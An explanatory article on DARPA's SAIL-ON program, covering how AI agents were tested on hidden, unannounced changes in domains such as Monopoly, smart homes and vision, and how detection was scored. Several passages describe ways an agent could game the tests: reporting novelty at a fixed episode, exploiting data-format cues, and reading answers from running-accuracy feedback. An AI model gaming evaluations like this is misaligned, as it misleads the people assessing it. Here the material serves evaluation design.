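# How DARPA's SAIL-ON program tested AI agents on hidden, unannounced changes

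## What was SAIL-ON, and who designed, built and judged?

Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) was a research program run from 2019 to 2023 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US Department of Defense. It studied how AI agents, programs that observe a setting and make decisions in it, perform when that setting changes without warning. DARPA paid one group of teams to build agents that could cope with such changes, and another to build the test settings and design the changes, which the agent builders did not know in advance.

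DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the formal call for proposals dated March 15, 2019, gives the agency's mission as making early technology investments that "create or prevent strategic surprise" for US national security. DARPA had introduced the program a month earlier in a news release, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), with an example from chess. Ted Senator, the program manager, asked readers to imagine the rules changing mid-game. The board might grow, the aim might become capturing all of the opponent's pawns, or rooks might start to move like bishops. A human player would notice and adjust, but DARPA thought the AI systems of the time would keep playing the old game until someone retrained them.

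Retraining takes data, and Senator doubted that the military could collect enough. Self-driving cars had learned from tens of millions of miles on roads with known rules. Nobody could practically gather that much data for vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory. A SAIL-ON agent would therefore have to adapt from a handful of examples while it worked.

The call for proposals asked for two kinds of research: principled ways to describe and generate novelty, and AI systems that act sensibly when they encounter it. DARPA planned 42 months of work from about October 2019, with an 18-month first phase to set up the infrastructure and two 12-month phases with harder challenges. It could have chosen not to fund the later phases, but the program completed all three. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), an editorial in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*,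 describes three major evaluations, each with more kinds of change and more test settings than the last. It is the broadest account of how the program turned out, but it was written by insiders, as its four authors include Senator and the leaders of two of the teams.

### What counted as novelty

DARPA used "novelty" to mean situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions." For example, a chess program assumes that the board has eight columns, even if its programmers never stated this, so a ninth column would be a novelty. The "open world" in the program's name is a setting where nobody can list every possible novelty in advance.

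Read literally, the definition makes novelty depend on the agent, because a change that breaks one agent's assumptions may leave another's intact. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) objected in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that two agents would then face the same novelty only if they had identical experience, which rules out a fair comparison. They preferred to define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of the agent. In practice, the program's tests were close to this definition, since the evaluators changed the world and then ran different agents in it.

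A novelty in this sense is a sudden, unannounced and lasting change, unlike an outlier, which is a rare event in a world that has not changed. A Monopoly player who throws double six twice in a row has seen an outlier and should carry on as before. If somebody has swapped in loaded dice, the double sixes will keep coming, and the player should reconsider which squares are worth owning. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Langley (2019) explicitly assumed that the changes are reasonably stable, so that an agent needs long-term learning rather than a short-term adjustment.

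Gradual drift differs from novelty mainly in pace. When the data reaching a system shift a little every month, there is time to gather new examples and retrain. Holder and colleagues draw a similar contrast with continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with a succession of new tasks or data, where change is typically slower and stays within the agent's abilities. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) discuss the program's Monopoly tests in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, a paper that dates from about 2021. They argue that research on drift and anomalies mostly concerns shifts in statistical distributions, while the novelties that matter in a board game are structural, such as a new kind of property or a third die. But one of their own examples of novelty, a die that becomes heavily biased, changes only a distribution. It counts as a novelty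 because the change happens at once and persists.

In DARPA's news release, Senator divided handling a novelty into four steps: recognize that the world has changed, characterize how it changed, adapt, and update one's model of the world. The call for proposals gave the example of sevens becoming wild partway through an evening of poker. An agent detects this novelty when it reports that something is different, characterizes it when it works out that sevens are now wild, and responds to it when it plays better than it would have under the old assumptions.

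Holder and colleagues report that success at one step often did not depend on success at the one before. Performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and some agents carried on well because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed. Being able to characterize a novelty also did not make agents significantly better at adapting to it. DARPA's decision to ask from the start for separate measures of detection and response looks sound in hindsight, because a single combined score would have hidden both results.

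### Eight types of novelty

A working group drawn from the teams sorted novelties into eight types. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) defines them, and Holder and colleagues supply the chess examples given here in parentheses. Objects are things without a will of their own (the board gains extra columns). Agents are other beings that do have a will (the opponent adopts a new opening strategy), and actions are what those beings do (the opponent takes longer over each move). Relations are static facts about how things relate to one another (rooks and bishops swap starting squares), while interactions are behaviors that affect several things together (a capture also removes the capturing piece). Rules are constraints on the whole world (every three turns, all pieces move forward one square). Goals are what other agents want (winning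 now requires capturing one piece of each type), and events are changes that no agent directly causes (captured pieces return after a delay). The AI agents being tested faced novel objects in the first phase, the next four types in the second, and rules, goals and events in the third.

The list changed during the program. According to Langley, Senator presented nine types to prospective bidders in March 2019, including "capabilities" and "context." The sixth of the later eight is called "rules" in some documents and "environment" in others, including the final version. The teams called the scheme a hierarchy, a term that Molineaux and colleagues say was kept only for historical reasons. Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain*, likewise warn that difficulty does not necessarily rise from one level to the next. A more serious weakness, which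 Molineaux and colleagues report, is that the definitions were loose enough for different groups to apply them by different standards. An "interaction" novelty in one test setting may therefore have little in common with one in another.

The type of a change is also a poor guide to whether it matters. Kejriwal and Thomas give an example from Monopoly, where a player must own every property of a color before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, form the blue group. If only Boardwalk is recolored lime green, each property becomes a group of one, and its owner can build on it at once. An agent that understands the game should take advantage of this. If both are recolored lime green, they still form a group of two, and nothing of consequence has changed. Program documents call this second kind of change, which alters the world without affecting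 performance, "nuisance" novelty, and Chadwick and colleagues advise designers to avoid it.

### Three technical areas

In its call for proposals, DARPA complained that existing work on novelty relied on ad hoc evaluations in which the researchers who built a solution also created the novelty. A researcher who knows that the test will add a third die can write an agent that counts dice, perhaps without meaning to, and the agent's success is then weak evidence that it can handle changes nobody thought of. Six years later, Holder and colleagues made the same criticism and added that such experiments misrepresent what agents can do in the open world. To address the problem, the program put what they call a firewall between evaluators and agent designers. It also made every agent work in several domains (test settings such as a game or an image-recognition task), so that an agent could not succeed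 with a trick specific to one.

DARPA divided the work into three technical areas. Teams in Technical Area 1, here called novelty teams, each had to choose a domain for which a competent AI system already existed. That system would provide a measure of normal performance. Each novelty team also had to write a novelty generator, software that inserts novelties of a chosen type and difficulty. Teams in Technical Area 2, the agent teams, had to build systems that could identify, characterize and respond to novelty. DARPA wanted only one novelty team per domain. At least two agent teams were to work in each domain, and each agent team was to face several domains but not necessarily all.

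DARPA closed Technical Area 3 to bidders and reserved it for a government team from federal laboratories or federally funded research centers. The team would independently verify the agent teams' systems in every phase, and build and run a final evaluation on a military problem. Public evidence of the military work includes *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), by Chadwick, Chao and colleagues from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, the Naval Research Laboratory and the research company CUBRC. The verification is harder to trace, and Holder and colleagues describe the military domain but mention no independent check of scores from the other domains.

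### The domains and the teams behind them

Holder and colleagues count ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. They divide the domains into interactive and perceptual ones. In an interactive domain, the agent has a goal and can act, so it can also try actions to find out what has changed. In a perceptual domain, the agent labels the inputs it receives and learns whether it was right only if someone gives it feedback.

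| Domain | What the agent does | Novelty team |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Plays against three scripted opponents | University of Southern California, with Purdue University |
| Angry Birds | Launches birds at structures in a physics simulator | Australian National University |
| PolyCraft, a version of Minecraft | Gathers materials and makes things | University of Texas at Dallas |
| CartPole | Keeps a pole upright on a moving cart | Washington State University |
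| ViZDoom | Fights in a first-person shooting game | Washington State University |
| Activity recognition | Identifies what a person is doing | Washington State University for smart-home sensor data; apparently PAR Government for video |
| Image recognition | Sorts images into classes | Apparently PAR Government |

The evidence for some of these pairings is stronger than for others. Baker (2020), in *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*, reports the Southern California partnership with Purdue, and *NovPhy* (2023) documents a test bed from the Australian team. The evidence for PAR Government, a defense contractor, is indirect. Vision agents took their tests through software called Sail-On Client, which communicates with the novelty team's server through a component called PAR Harness. These pairings account for five of the six evaluation teams, and the sixth team and its domain remain uncertain.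 Doctor and colleagues thank sixteen organizations for their part in the list of novelty types, which matches the total of ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, but they do not say which organizations built agents and which built tests.

Among the organizations building agents, Kitware (2020), a computer-vision company, announced that it had received an award to develop adaptive systems. Herd reports in *Shrivastava Receives $2.5M from DARPA to Teach AI Systems Adaption* that the University of Maryland received $2.5 million for similar work with researchers at Columbia and Carnegie Mellon. Charles River Analytics, Xerox PARC and Tufts University also built agents.

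DARPA had expected each novelty team to write a generator for a single domain, but the table shows that Washington State produced three. Monopoly met the requirement of at least two agent teams per domain, since Kejriwal and Thomas mention three. Holder and colleagues write that by the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains plus the military one.

### Could one organization do both jobs?

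DARPA's rules let an organization bid for both Technical Area 1 and Technical Area 2, with a separate proposal for each, and DARPA reserved the right to accept both. The bidder had to explain how its own agent would gain no advantage over other teams' agents when it faced the bidder's own novelty generator. DARPA suggested two ways to manage this but required neither. The bidder could test its agent only in other teams' domains, or it could plan to stop information passing from its agent researchers to its novelty researchers unless other teams' agent researchers were equally involved.

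DARPA's general requirement covered the risk that novelty designers would tip off colleagues who were building agents. Its example for that second safeguard addressed a subtler risk. Even without cheating, a novelty team that knew how a particular agent worked could end up designing changes that the agent happened to handle well. The agency said it wanted generators free of bias "in any unknown or subtle way" toward any one approach.

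DARPA seems never to have needed the provision for its lead contractors. If the sixteen organizations that Doctor and colleagues thank are the ten agent teams and the six evaluation teams, then none of them led both kinds of work. The firewall covered the novelties but did not stop the two sides from working together. They jointly revised the list of novelty types, as the call for proposals required, so the agent builders knew the categories even when they did not know the specific novelties. They also published together. Eric Kildebeck, who led the Texas team behind PolyCraft, co-wrote the main paper on the Tufts agent, which reports tests in that domain. The paper came out in 2024, after the program had ended, and the shared authorship is no evidence that anyone leaked a hidden novelty.

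### Shared generators, unpredictable novelties

In its call for proposals, DARPA told novelty teams to give their generator software to agent teams, with documentation and technical support, "for use in evaluation." The agent teams would then share the results and comment on the generator. But DARPA also said that a novelty team's most important challenge was making sure agent teams could not easily predict the novelties. These demands were in tension, because an agent team with the generator on its own computers could run it many times before the test.

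DARPA probably meant to reconcile the two through the design of the software. It preferred generators that compose unpredictable situations to ones that pick from a large stock of prepared cases. If a generator can produce an almost endless variety of changes, having its code reveals less about which change will come next. Such a generator is hard to build. Looking back in 2023, Molineaux and colleagues observed that experts still made the novelties by hand for each domain, and offered their own framework as a way to generate them without limit.

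The Monopoly team took a simpler approach and split its generator in two. Kejriwal and Thomas describe a public example generator, on which agent teams could practice, and a second one for evaluations, which they kept private. The evaluations drew on only some 45 to 50 novelties, so sharing the software would have exposed them and ruined the test. The evaluators therefore ran the agents themselves, although under the call for proposals agent teams were to use the generators and report the results. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), a paper from one of the agent teams, describes the evaluator as independent and separately funded by DARPA.

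Holder and colleagues judge the separation essential, but they count among the program's lessons that peer reviewers have difficulty verifying results when the novelties and the methods for generating them stay hidden.

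## How were the changes kept hidden from the agents and their builders?

The firewall between the teams had to keep agent builders from knowing which changes their agent would face. It also had to keep anyone from telling the agent during a test that a change had arrived, because the agent was supposed to detect the change itself. The program's standard format for this was the trial, a sequence of episodes that begins normally and then introduces one lasting novelty at an undisclosed point.

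### One tournament of Monopoly

In Monopoly, each episode is a game and each trial is a tournament. Before the formal evaluation, the University of Southern California team ran each agent for a while to check that it did not crash. Kejriwal and Thomas call this the bake-in period. The agent then started a tournament against three scripted opponents under the ordinary rules, and the evaluators recorded the share of games it won. According to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, a tournament had 100 games, with a limit of three hours on each.

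From a certain game in the tournament onward, the simulator changed each game before the first roll of the dice. Only the evaluators knew which game would be the first to change. Kejriwal and Thomas write that it varied within a narrow range, but the agent builders, from Arizona State and Tufts, believed it could be any of the 100, which suggests that they did not know the range. The change could also take a different form in each game. If it was to the number of dice, the simulator could pick three, four or five for each game, with fixed odds for each number.

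On its turn, the agent received the state of the board and a record of what the other players had done since its last move, although it couldn't see some of their actions. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that compared this information with what it expected. For example, a player with $500 who pays the usual $50 to leave jail should have $450. If the player has $477 instead, the fine must now be $23, so the agent detects the change and identifies the new rule in one step.

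Other novelties were harder to see. An agent can recognize a loaded die only by watching many rolls. Some rule changes stay hidden until the agent takes a particular action. In one example from Thai and colleagues, a player who builds on one property in a color group must build on all the others in the same move, or lose the new buildings. An agent that never completes a color group won't encounter this rule.

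The agent had to keep playing and could not go offline to retrain. Once it was confident that something had changed, it had to send a yes-or-no signal, but it did not have to identify the change. It could see who won each game, but Kejriwal and Thomas limited it to its prior model of the game and what any player could observe, so it could not receive a message confirming that its signal was right. An agent that raised a false alarm in the third game would go on believing the game had changed until its own observations showed otherwise.

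Monopoly involves so much luck that one tournament is a poor measure of an agent, so the evaluators ran several for each novelty. Thai and colleagues report more than 60 novelties and at least 600 tournaments, or roughly ten tournaments per novelty and 60,000 games in all. Each tournament contained only one novelty, so that it would be clear which change the agent was reacting to.

### 200 days in a smart home

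The smart-home trials followed the same plan but used a different kind of feedback. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes trials of 200 episodes, each covering one day in a home fitted with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Lawrence Holder's group at Washington State University took its data from four real homes. The tests needed more days than had been recorded, so the group used software that learned the patterns in the real data and generated similar days.

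Each time a sensor changed state, the agent received a time-stamped set of readings and had to name what the resident was doing, choosing from 11 activities such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. The agent had to give from a few hundred to more than a thousand answers a day. After each answer, the test software gave the agent its accuracy so far that day.

The novelty started on a random day between 30 and 50 and lasted until day 200. In one case, the resident began to fake departures, as some of the older people in the real homes had done to persuade a caregiver that they were going for walks. Washington State imitated this by adding 6, 12 or 18 false departures and returns to each day. An agent that treated them as real would report that the resident had left home when the resident was still cooking, for example. It could learn to spot the fakes because they were much shorter than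 a real walk and came at odd times.

To learn this, the agent needed correct answers, and it received none until it reported a novelty. The software then supplied them within a budget, which Holder, Eaves and colleagues set at 50%. An agent can game such a test by waiting until it is almost certain before reporting, which avoids false alarms. The rule discouraged this because each day of waiting in this trial was also a day without correct answers to learn from.

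An agent that kept count could use its running accuracy to check every answer from the first day. Suppose it had 8 of its first 10 answers right, for an accuracy of 80%. If the figure rose to 81.8% after the next answer, that answer was right, and if it fell to 72.7%, it was wrong. The budget therefore controlled only access to the right answer after a mistake. A sudden fall in accuracy was also a clue that something had changed, and the agent in these experiments, OTACON, used its own performance to check its conclusions.

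The timing of the novelty had to be hidden as much as its content. Every trial in these experiments contained a novelty, and it always arrived by day 50. An agent whose builders knew this could ignore the sensors and report a novelty on day 51 of each trial. It would detect every novelty with no false alarms and an average delay of about 11 days. OTACON clearly did not do this, since it often reported much later or not at all. But the same trick would work in any domain where the novelty always arrives within a narrow range of times, as it did in Monopoly. Including some trials with no novelty would defeat the trick.

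### System detection and given detection

An agent may do badly after a change because it failed to detect the change, or because it detected it but could not adapt. The smart-home feedback rule makes these causes hard to tell apart, because an agent that misses the change never receives the answers it needs to adapt.

The program's software for the vision domains ran tests under two conditions, which its developers describe in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*. Under "system detection," the agent has to find the novelty itself. It receives images or videos in small batches. For each batch, it gives a probability that the world has changed and assigns each item either to a known class or to a single class for everything unknown. Under "given detection," the software tells the agent in advance which image or video will be the first after the change, and the agent only has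 to classify. The teams called this signal the red light.

Under system detection, an agent's accuracy might fall from 90% to 60% after a novelty. If it recovers to 85% when given the red light, it was able to adapt but had not noticed the change. If it stays at 60%, something other than failing to notice the change was holding it back. The comparison is cleanest when the red light is the only difference between the two runs. Where reporting a novelty also unlocks correct answers, an agent told of the change at once may get more feedback too, which could account for some of its improvement.

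Washington State University (WSU) released a portable version of its generator for CartPole and ViZDoom, with instructions that include a setting for whether the agent is told that a novelty is present. If it is told, it can also get hints at several levels. For a practice novelty in CartPole that makes the cart heavier, the lowest level gives only the type of novelty. The next adds that the cart is involved, the one after that adds that its mass has changed, and the fullest hint adds that the mass has increased. An agent that fails with no hint but succeeds once it is told about the mass had trouble characterizing the novelty. If it still fails with the fullest hint, its weakness is in adapting.

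WSU's program runs trials with hints between trials without them. An agent that remembered everything could carry a hint about one novelty into a later trial where it was supposed to discover that novelty by itself. To prevent this, WSU told agent teams to save the agent's state after training and restore it before each trial. Each team's own code did the reset, so the safeguard depended on the team following the instructions.

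The software offered the two conditions in more places than DARPA used them. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* describes a second vision protocol, also with and without the red light, in which the agent sorts unknown items into new classes it creates. According to a notice on the page, DARPA's evaluation did not use this protocol. Holder, Eaves and colleagues report smart-home results only for hidden novelties.

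### What the evaluation server held back

In the vision domains, the agent and the correct answers were on different computers. The agent team ran its agent with Sail-On Client, which communicated with the novelty team's evaluation server. The client requested the test identifiers, opened a session, and then requested a batch. It received a list of addresses where the agent could find the images or videos. The agent could ask for feedback on particular items only after it had judged the batch and the client had sent back the results.

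The agent had to commit to its answers before receiving feedback, so feedback on a batch could help it only with later batches. Feedback could cover detection, characterization or the correct label, and a setting listed in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Protocol API* appears to cap the number of items. The same page shows feedback software for three vision tasks: classifying images, recognizing activities and transcribing documents.

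*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) used a related protocol in which an agent first classified a set of videos and then ranked them in the order it should receive their labels. The evaluation software revealed labels for only a set percentage of the videos, starting from the top of the list. The number of labels was limited because, outside the laboratory, somebody has to pay people to label videos.

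The server withheld the labels and, under system detection, the injection point, but it had to give the agent access to the images. The image addresses could even point to a repository that both sides already shared. The client software could also process a whole dataset in advance and save the results, so a team could have examined later images before its agent judged the earlier ones. There is no sign that any team misused this, but dividing the images into batches would not have prevented it. The software settings also include a number of "pre-novelty batches," which is passed to the agent at the start. If these batches were guaranteed to be normal, the agent had a fair chance to learn what normal looked like, but it also knew that any alarm it raised during them would be false.

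Agent teams could run the client without a server, but only if they had the files with the correct answers. This local mode was useful for practice and for tests that the novelty team had released, but it would not have worked for a secret test because anyone able to run it could read the answers.

In Monopoly, by contrast, the agent went to the evaluators and ran on their computers, so its builders learned only what the evaluators chose to report. An agent running on its builders' computers can record everything it receives, and the builders can search the record after a test for signs of what changed. This was possible in the vision domains and at WSU, whose instructions have agents connect to the university's server over the internet. Keeping the Monopoly novelties hidden after a test was valuable because the team planned to use them again.

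### Single-blind and double-blind tests

A test is single-blind when the agent builders do not know the novelties. This removes the bias DARPA was most worried about, that builders will fit an agent to the novelties it will face.

*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reports a test of this kind on an agent from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The Southern California team made several versions of Monopoly, each with a different novelty, and told the agent's builders only that any rule or attribute of the board might change. The changes were hidden from the builders only in the detection test. To measure adaptation, Peng and colleagues chose the changes themselves, raising the price of some properties to $1,499 or cutting some rents to zero, and then retrained the agent. The paper is therefore better evidence that the agent could detect unforeseen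 changes than that it could adapt to them.

A double-blind test also keeps the novelty designers from knowing how the agents work. DARPA had worried that designers might favor an agent they knew well, but designers might also work against it. For example, if they knew that one agent checked every player's cash after every payment, they might make the test harder for that agent by leaving out novelties that alter payments. In the double-blind test that Thai and colleagues describe, the evaluators hid all information about the novelties from the builders, and the builders hid their architecture and methods from the evaluators.

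Published accounts use terms such as "double-blind" loosely. Kejriwal and Thomas call an experiment "double-blind" when one team develops the agents and an independent team inserts the novelties and runs the tests. Under that definition, the evaluators can still learn about the agents. Kejriwal and Thomas knew that two of the three agent teams they had evaluated relied on methods such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and they had seen which novelties each agent missed. Researchers at Arizona State and Tufts had also described an earlier agent in print in 2021, two years before Thai and colleagues, from the same two universities, published their results.

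The Monopoly evaluators were therefore probably only partly blinded. They may have known nothing about the design of the version they were testing, but they could have known a good deal about its predecessors. This matters less than it would in a medical trial, where a doctor who knows which patients received the drug may judge their symptoms differently. In Monopoly, software counts the wins and records the signals, so the evaluators' opinion of an agent does not affect its score. Their knowledge could still bias which novelties they chose, but it would not affect novelties made before they knew anything about an agent.

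The smart-home experiments were single-blind. Holder, Eaves and colleagues say that OTACON's developers learned what the novelties were only after the evaluation, but they do not say that the novelty designers knew nothing about OTACON. The two groups later wrote up the results together. OTACON's design offers some evidence that the novelties stayed secret. Its developers equipped it to handle entirely new activities, but the tests never included any because Washington State had no real data on them. Developers who knew this in advance would have had little reason to prepare for new activities.

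### Why missed novelties stayed secret

Peng and colleagues did not learn which novelties their agent had missed in a test. They explain that the evaluation was continuing and that, if they knew the missed novelties, they could specialize their agent and "artificially inflate" later results. For example, adding a check for each missed novelty would raise the agent's score in the next round without making it any better at handling surprises.

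This was a real risk because Kejriwal and Thomas reused their small library of novelties from one evaluation to the next. Handmade novelties were slow to replace, and reusing them let the team compare rounds, since a higher score on entirely new novelties might mean only that those were easier. As a compromise, the team periodically released small sets of used novelties for builders to learn from and kept the rest for the next evaluation.

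Secrecy made failures hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues noticed that their agent's win rate did not always fall when it missed a novelty. They suggested that some of these novelties may not have required a change of strategy, but they could not check this without knowing what the novelties were.

Even without the details, the builders could learn something from each round. In 2021 the Arizona State and Tufts team received separate scores for three kinds of novelty (the program's earlier scheme of classes, attributes and representations), each at three levels of difficulty. If the evaluators had spread about 50 novelties evenly over these nine groups, each group would have had five or six. A low score in one group would then have shown the builders which kind of change to work on before the next round, though not what the specific changes were.

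Washington State, by contrast, told OTACON's developers about the smart-home novelties after the evaluation, and the published paper describes all eight types at three levels of difficulty. Builders and reviewers can now examine each result, but those novelties can no longer serve as a blind test for new agents. Releasing a few novelties at a time, as the Monopoly team did, is a reasonable way to let people examine some results while keeping other novelties for blind tests.

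### How far did the secrecy hold?

The builders did know the program's eight types of novelty, which they had helped to define. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) presents these types as the basic elements of any open-world domain. If that is right, builders learned little from the list, because any change would have to fall under one of the eight. *NovPhy* argues for sharing the list because the categories help designers cover a wide range of novelties and help everyone see which kinds an agent cannot handle.

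But builders could use the list to prepare. The agent that Thai and colleagues built had modules that each looked for a specific type of novelty, and its detection procedure labeled what it found with terms from the program's list. WSU also announced practice novelties of types six, seven and eight in its release notes. Those types were reserved for the last phase of the program, so anyone reading the notes could tell what kinds of change to expect next. Knowing the types helps much less than knowing the novelties themselves, but an agent organized around eight known types still has help it would not have in the open world.

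Practice novelties revealed more, because they were concrete. WSU published the code for its examples, which in CartPole included blocks that attracted one another and new blocks that appeared over time. The Monopoly team's public generator could raise the number of dice from two to as many as five. The agent from Arizona State and Tufts had a component that checked for added or missing dice, extra sides and uneven odds. Its builders may well have thought of this themselves, since dice are an obvious thing to change in Monopoly. But if a hidden novelty also involved dice, a success would be weak evidence of how well the agent copes with unforeseen changes.

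There was still a strong case for practice novelties, which let builders find programming errors without seeing the real test. An agent that has never received data for a board with a new color may crash, and the evaluators would then be measuring a programming error. OTACON's developers also needed sample changes to decide how much new data the agent should collect before retraining. They designed their own, which is safer because the people who create the test novelties don't have to reveal anything.

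The agent and the test had to share a data format, which created a subtler leak because the format could reveal what might change. In one smart-home novelty, new sensors come into use. Washington State included these sensors from the start and had them report zero until the novelty began, so the format stayed the same and the agent kept working. But an attentive builder might have noticed that some sensors never registered anything and guessed that they would later become active. Adding the sensors only when the novelty began would have removed this clue, but it could have broken agents that expected a fixed number of readings.

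In Monopoly, the data sent to the agent listed some of the attributes that a novelty could alter, so an agent could catch those changes by comparing the latest values with the old ones. This seems fair for a rent or a color, because a human player can read them off the board. But Kejriwal and Thomas objected to agents using "syntactic" cues, meaning quirks of the data format that have nothing to do with the game. They asked builders not to exploit such cues and acknowledged that this kind of evaluation always needs some good faith. Fair cues and syntactic ones are not always easy to tell apart, and the best protection is for evaluators to inspect the data for syntactic cues before the test.

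Hiding a novelty from the builders also does not guarantee that it is new to the agent. A vision model trained on a large image collection may already have seen the "unknown" class. Prijatelj and colleagues, who built their tests from public videos, asked that agents have no prior knowledge, or at least that builders state what prior knowledge their agents have. Otherwise, they argued, the test measures how much the earlier training overlapped with the task.

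The team that designed a domain usually ran the tests and computed the scores. The Southern California team wrote the Monopoly simulator, programmed the opponents, created the novelties and reported the results. Washington State's smart-home software generated the novelties, calculated the measures and supplied the baseline agent. This arrangement did not expose any novelty to the agent builders, and it limited the number of people who knew the secrets. The designers were also best able to tell a failed agent from a fault in the simulator. But they were also the people best placed to find simulator errors or a weak baseline, and those problems would have been their own mistakes. Both teams published their simulator and baseline agents, so outsiders can check those parts, but not the novelties that remain secret.

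## How were slow detection, misses and false alarms scored?

An agent can report a hidden novelty too early, too late or not at all. In its call for proposals, DARPA planned to track detection against the number of novel examples an agent had seen, such as the poker hands it had played since sevens became wild. The program settled on three summary scores instead. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* gives the formulas for the vision domains, and teams in other domains used close variants.

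Suppose that in one trial the novelty enters at episode *s* and the agent first reports novelty at episode *a*. This is a correctly detected trial (CDT) if *a* is equal to or later than *s*, and a false-alarm trial if *a* is earlier than *s*. If the agent never reports anything, it is a miss. The scores are then:

- CDT share = correctly detected trials ÷ all trials
- False-alarm share = false-alarm trials ÷ all trials
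- Detection delay = sum of (*a* − *s*) over the correctly detected trials ÷ number of correctly detected trials

The delay's official name, FN-CDT, refers to false negatives in correctly detected trials, because every novel episode that the agent treats as normal is a false negative. An agent that reports the novelty in the episode where it enters has a delay of zero. An agent with no correctly detected trials has no delay score. Misses had no separate score, but their share is 100% minus the first two shares.

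### Ten trials scored by hand

As an example, an agent might run ten trials of 100 episodes each, with the novelty entering at episode 41. It raises a false alarm before episode 41 in two trials and raises no alarm in another. In the remaining seven, its first alarm comes at episode 41, 43, 45, 46, 50, 55 or 70. Its CDT share is 70%, its false-alarm share is 20%, and it misses 10% of the novelties. The seven delays are 0, 2, 4, 5, 9, 14 and 29 episodes, which total 63 and average 9. The slowest trial accounts for almost half of the total, and without it the mean would be below 6.

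A more cautious agent might report only the most obvious changes. Suppose it raises the alarm at episodes 41, 43 and 45 in the three easiest trials and raises none in the other seven. Its mean delay is 2 episodes, less than a quarter of the first agent's, even though it was no faster in any trial. Its average is lower because it missed the novelties that the first agent was slow to find, and misses don't count toward the average.

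| Agent | CDT share | False-alarm share | Misses | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70% | 20% | 10% | 9 |
| Cautious agent | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2 |
| Reports at episode 1 of every trial | 0% | 100% | 0% | None |
| Reports at episode 100 of every trial | 100% | 0% | 0% | 59 |

DARPA's original idea of counting novel examples avoids this problem. One can plot the share of all ten trials in which an agent correctly detects the change within a given delay. At a delay of 4 episodes, both agents are at 30%. The first agent rises to 50% at 9 episodes and 70% at 29, while the cautious agent stays at 30%. The cautious agent is never ahead at any delay, and its advantage is that it raises no false alarms, which the delay does not measure.

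Holder, Eaves and colleagues published a case that shows how misleading the detection delay can be. They tested the Drift Detection Method, a standard technique that looks for a rise in a classifier's error rate, on smart-home trials in which visitors arrive. Its mean delay was zero, against 0.9 days for their own agent, OTACON. But the Drift Detection Method correctly detected the change in only two of the 90 trials (2.2%). In the other 88, it raised a false alarm before any visitor came.

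### When a false alarm counts as a success

The definition above rules out any trial with an early alarm, but the formula DARPA SAIL-ON published does not clearly do so. Under that formula, a trial is correctly detected if the agent reports a changed world anywhere in the post-novelty part, whatever it reported earlier. The delay is the number of post-novelty items the agent treats as normal.

Read literally, these formulas reward false alarms. Suppose the first agent in the example leaves its alarm on after raising it. In the two false-alarm trials, the alarm is already on when the novelty enters at episode 41, so both trials also count as correct detections with a delay of zero. The CDT share rises from 70% to 90%, and the mean delay falls from 9 episodes to 7. Because the same two trials still count as false alarms, detections, false alarms and misses add up to 120%. An agent that reported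 novelty in the first episode of every trial would have a CDT share of 100% and a mean delay of zero, and only its false-alarm share would show the problem.

The program's researchers probably intended the strict version. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) adds the missing condition to the formula, so that a trial counts only if it has no false positives and at least one true positive. Pinto and Renz belonged to the Australian team behind the Angry Birds domain, and two of their co-authors worked at the Naval Research Laboratory. Holder, Eaves and colleagues give the same definition in words, and their results fit it. They tested three detection methods on eight types of novelty, and in 23 of the 24 cases the CDT and false-alarm shares add up to no more than 100%, as that definition requires. The exception is a pair of 86.5% and 14.4%.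 No whole number of trials out of 90 gives 86.5%, so it is probably a misprint for 85.6%.

The program's scoring software has a similar problem, because one function gives a complete miss the same score as an immediate detection. That function, in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics*, looks only at the novel items in a test and finds the first one for which the agent's probability of novelty reaches a threshold. It then adds one to the position, so an immediate detection scores 1 where the published formula would give 0. If the probability never reaches the threshold, the search returns the first position by default, and the miss also scores 1. Another function records the positions of the agent's first alarm and the first novel item. Calculating the delay from those two positions avoids the problem, provided false alarms and misses are set aside first.

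Both functions repeat their calculation at nine thresholds, from 0.175 to 0.9. A low threshold makes an agent quicker to report novelty but more prone to false alarms, so one agent can have nine different delays. In the Angry Birds experiments, Pinto and colleagues had each agent supply its own threshold, so the test also covered the choice of threshold, which an unsupervised agent would have to make itself.

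### An agent that ignores the evidence

Reading all three scores together solves the problem of the cautious agent, but an agent can still score well without detecting anything. An agent that ignores the sensors and always reports novelty at episode 51 of a smart-home trial gets a CDT share of 100% and no false alarms. Its mean delay is 11 episodes, because the novelty is equally likely to enter at any episode from 30 to 50.

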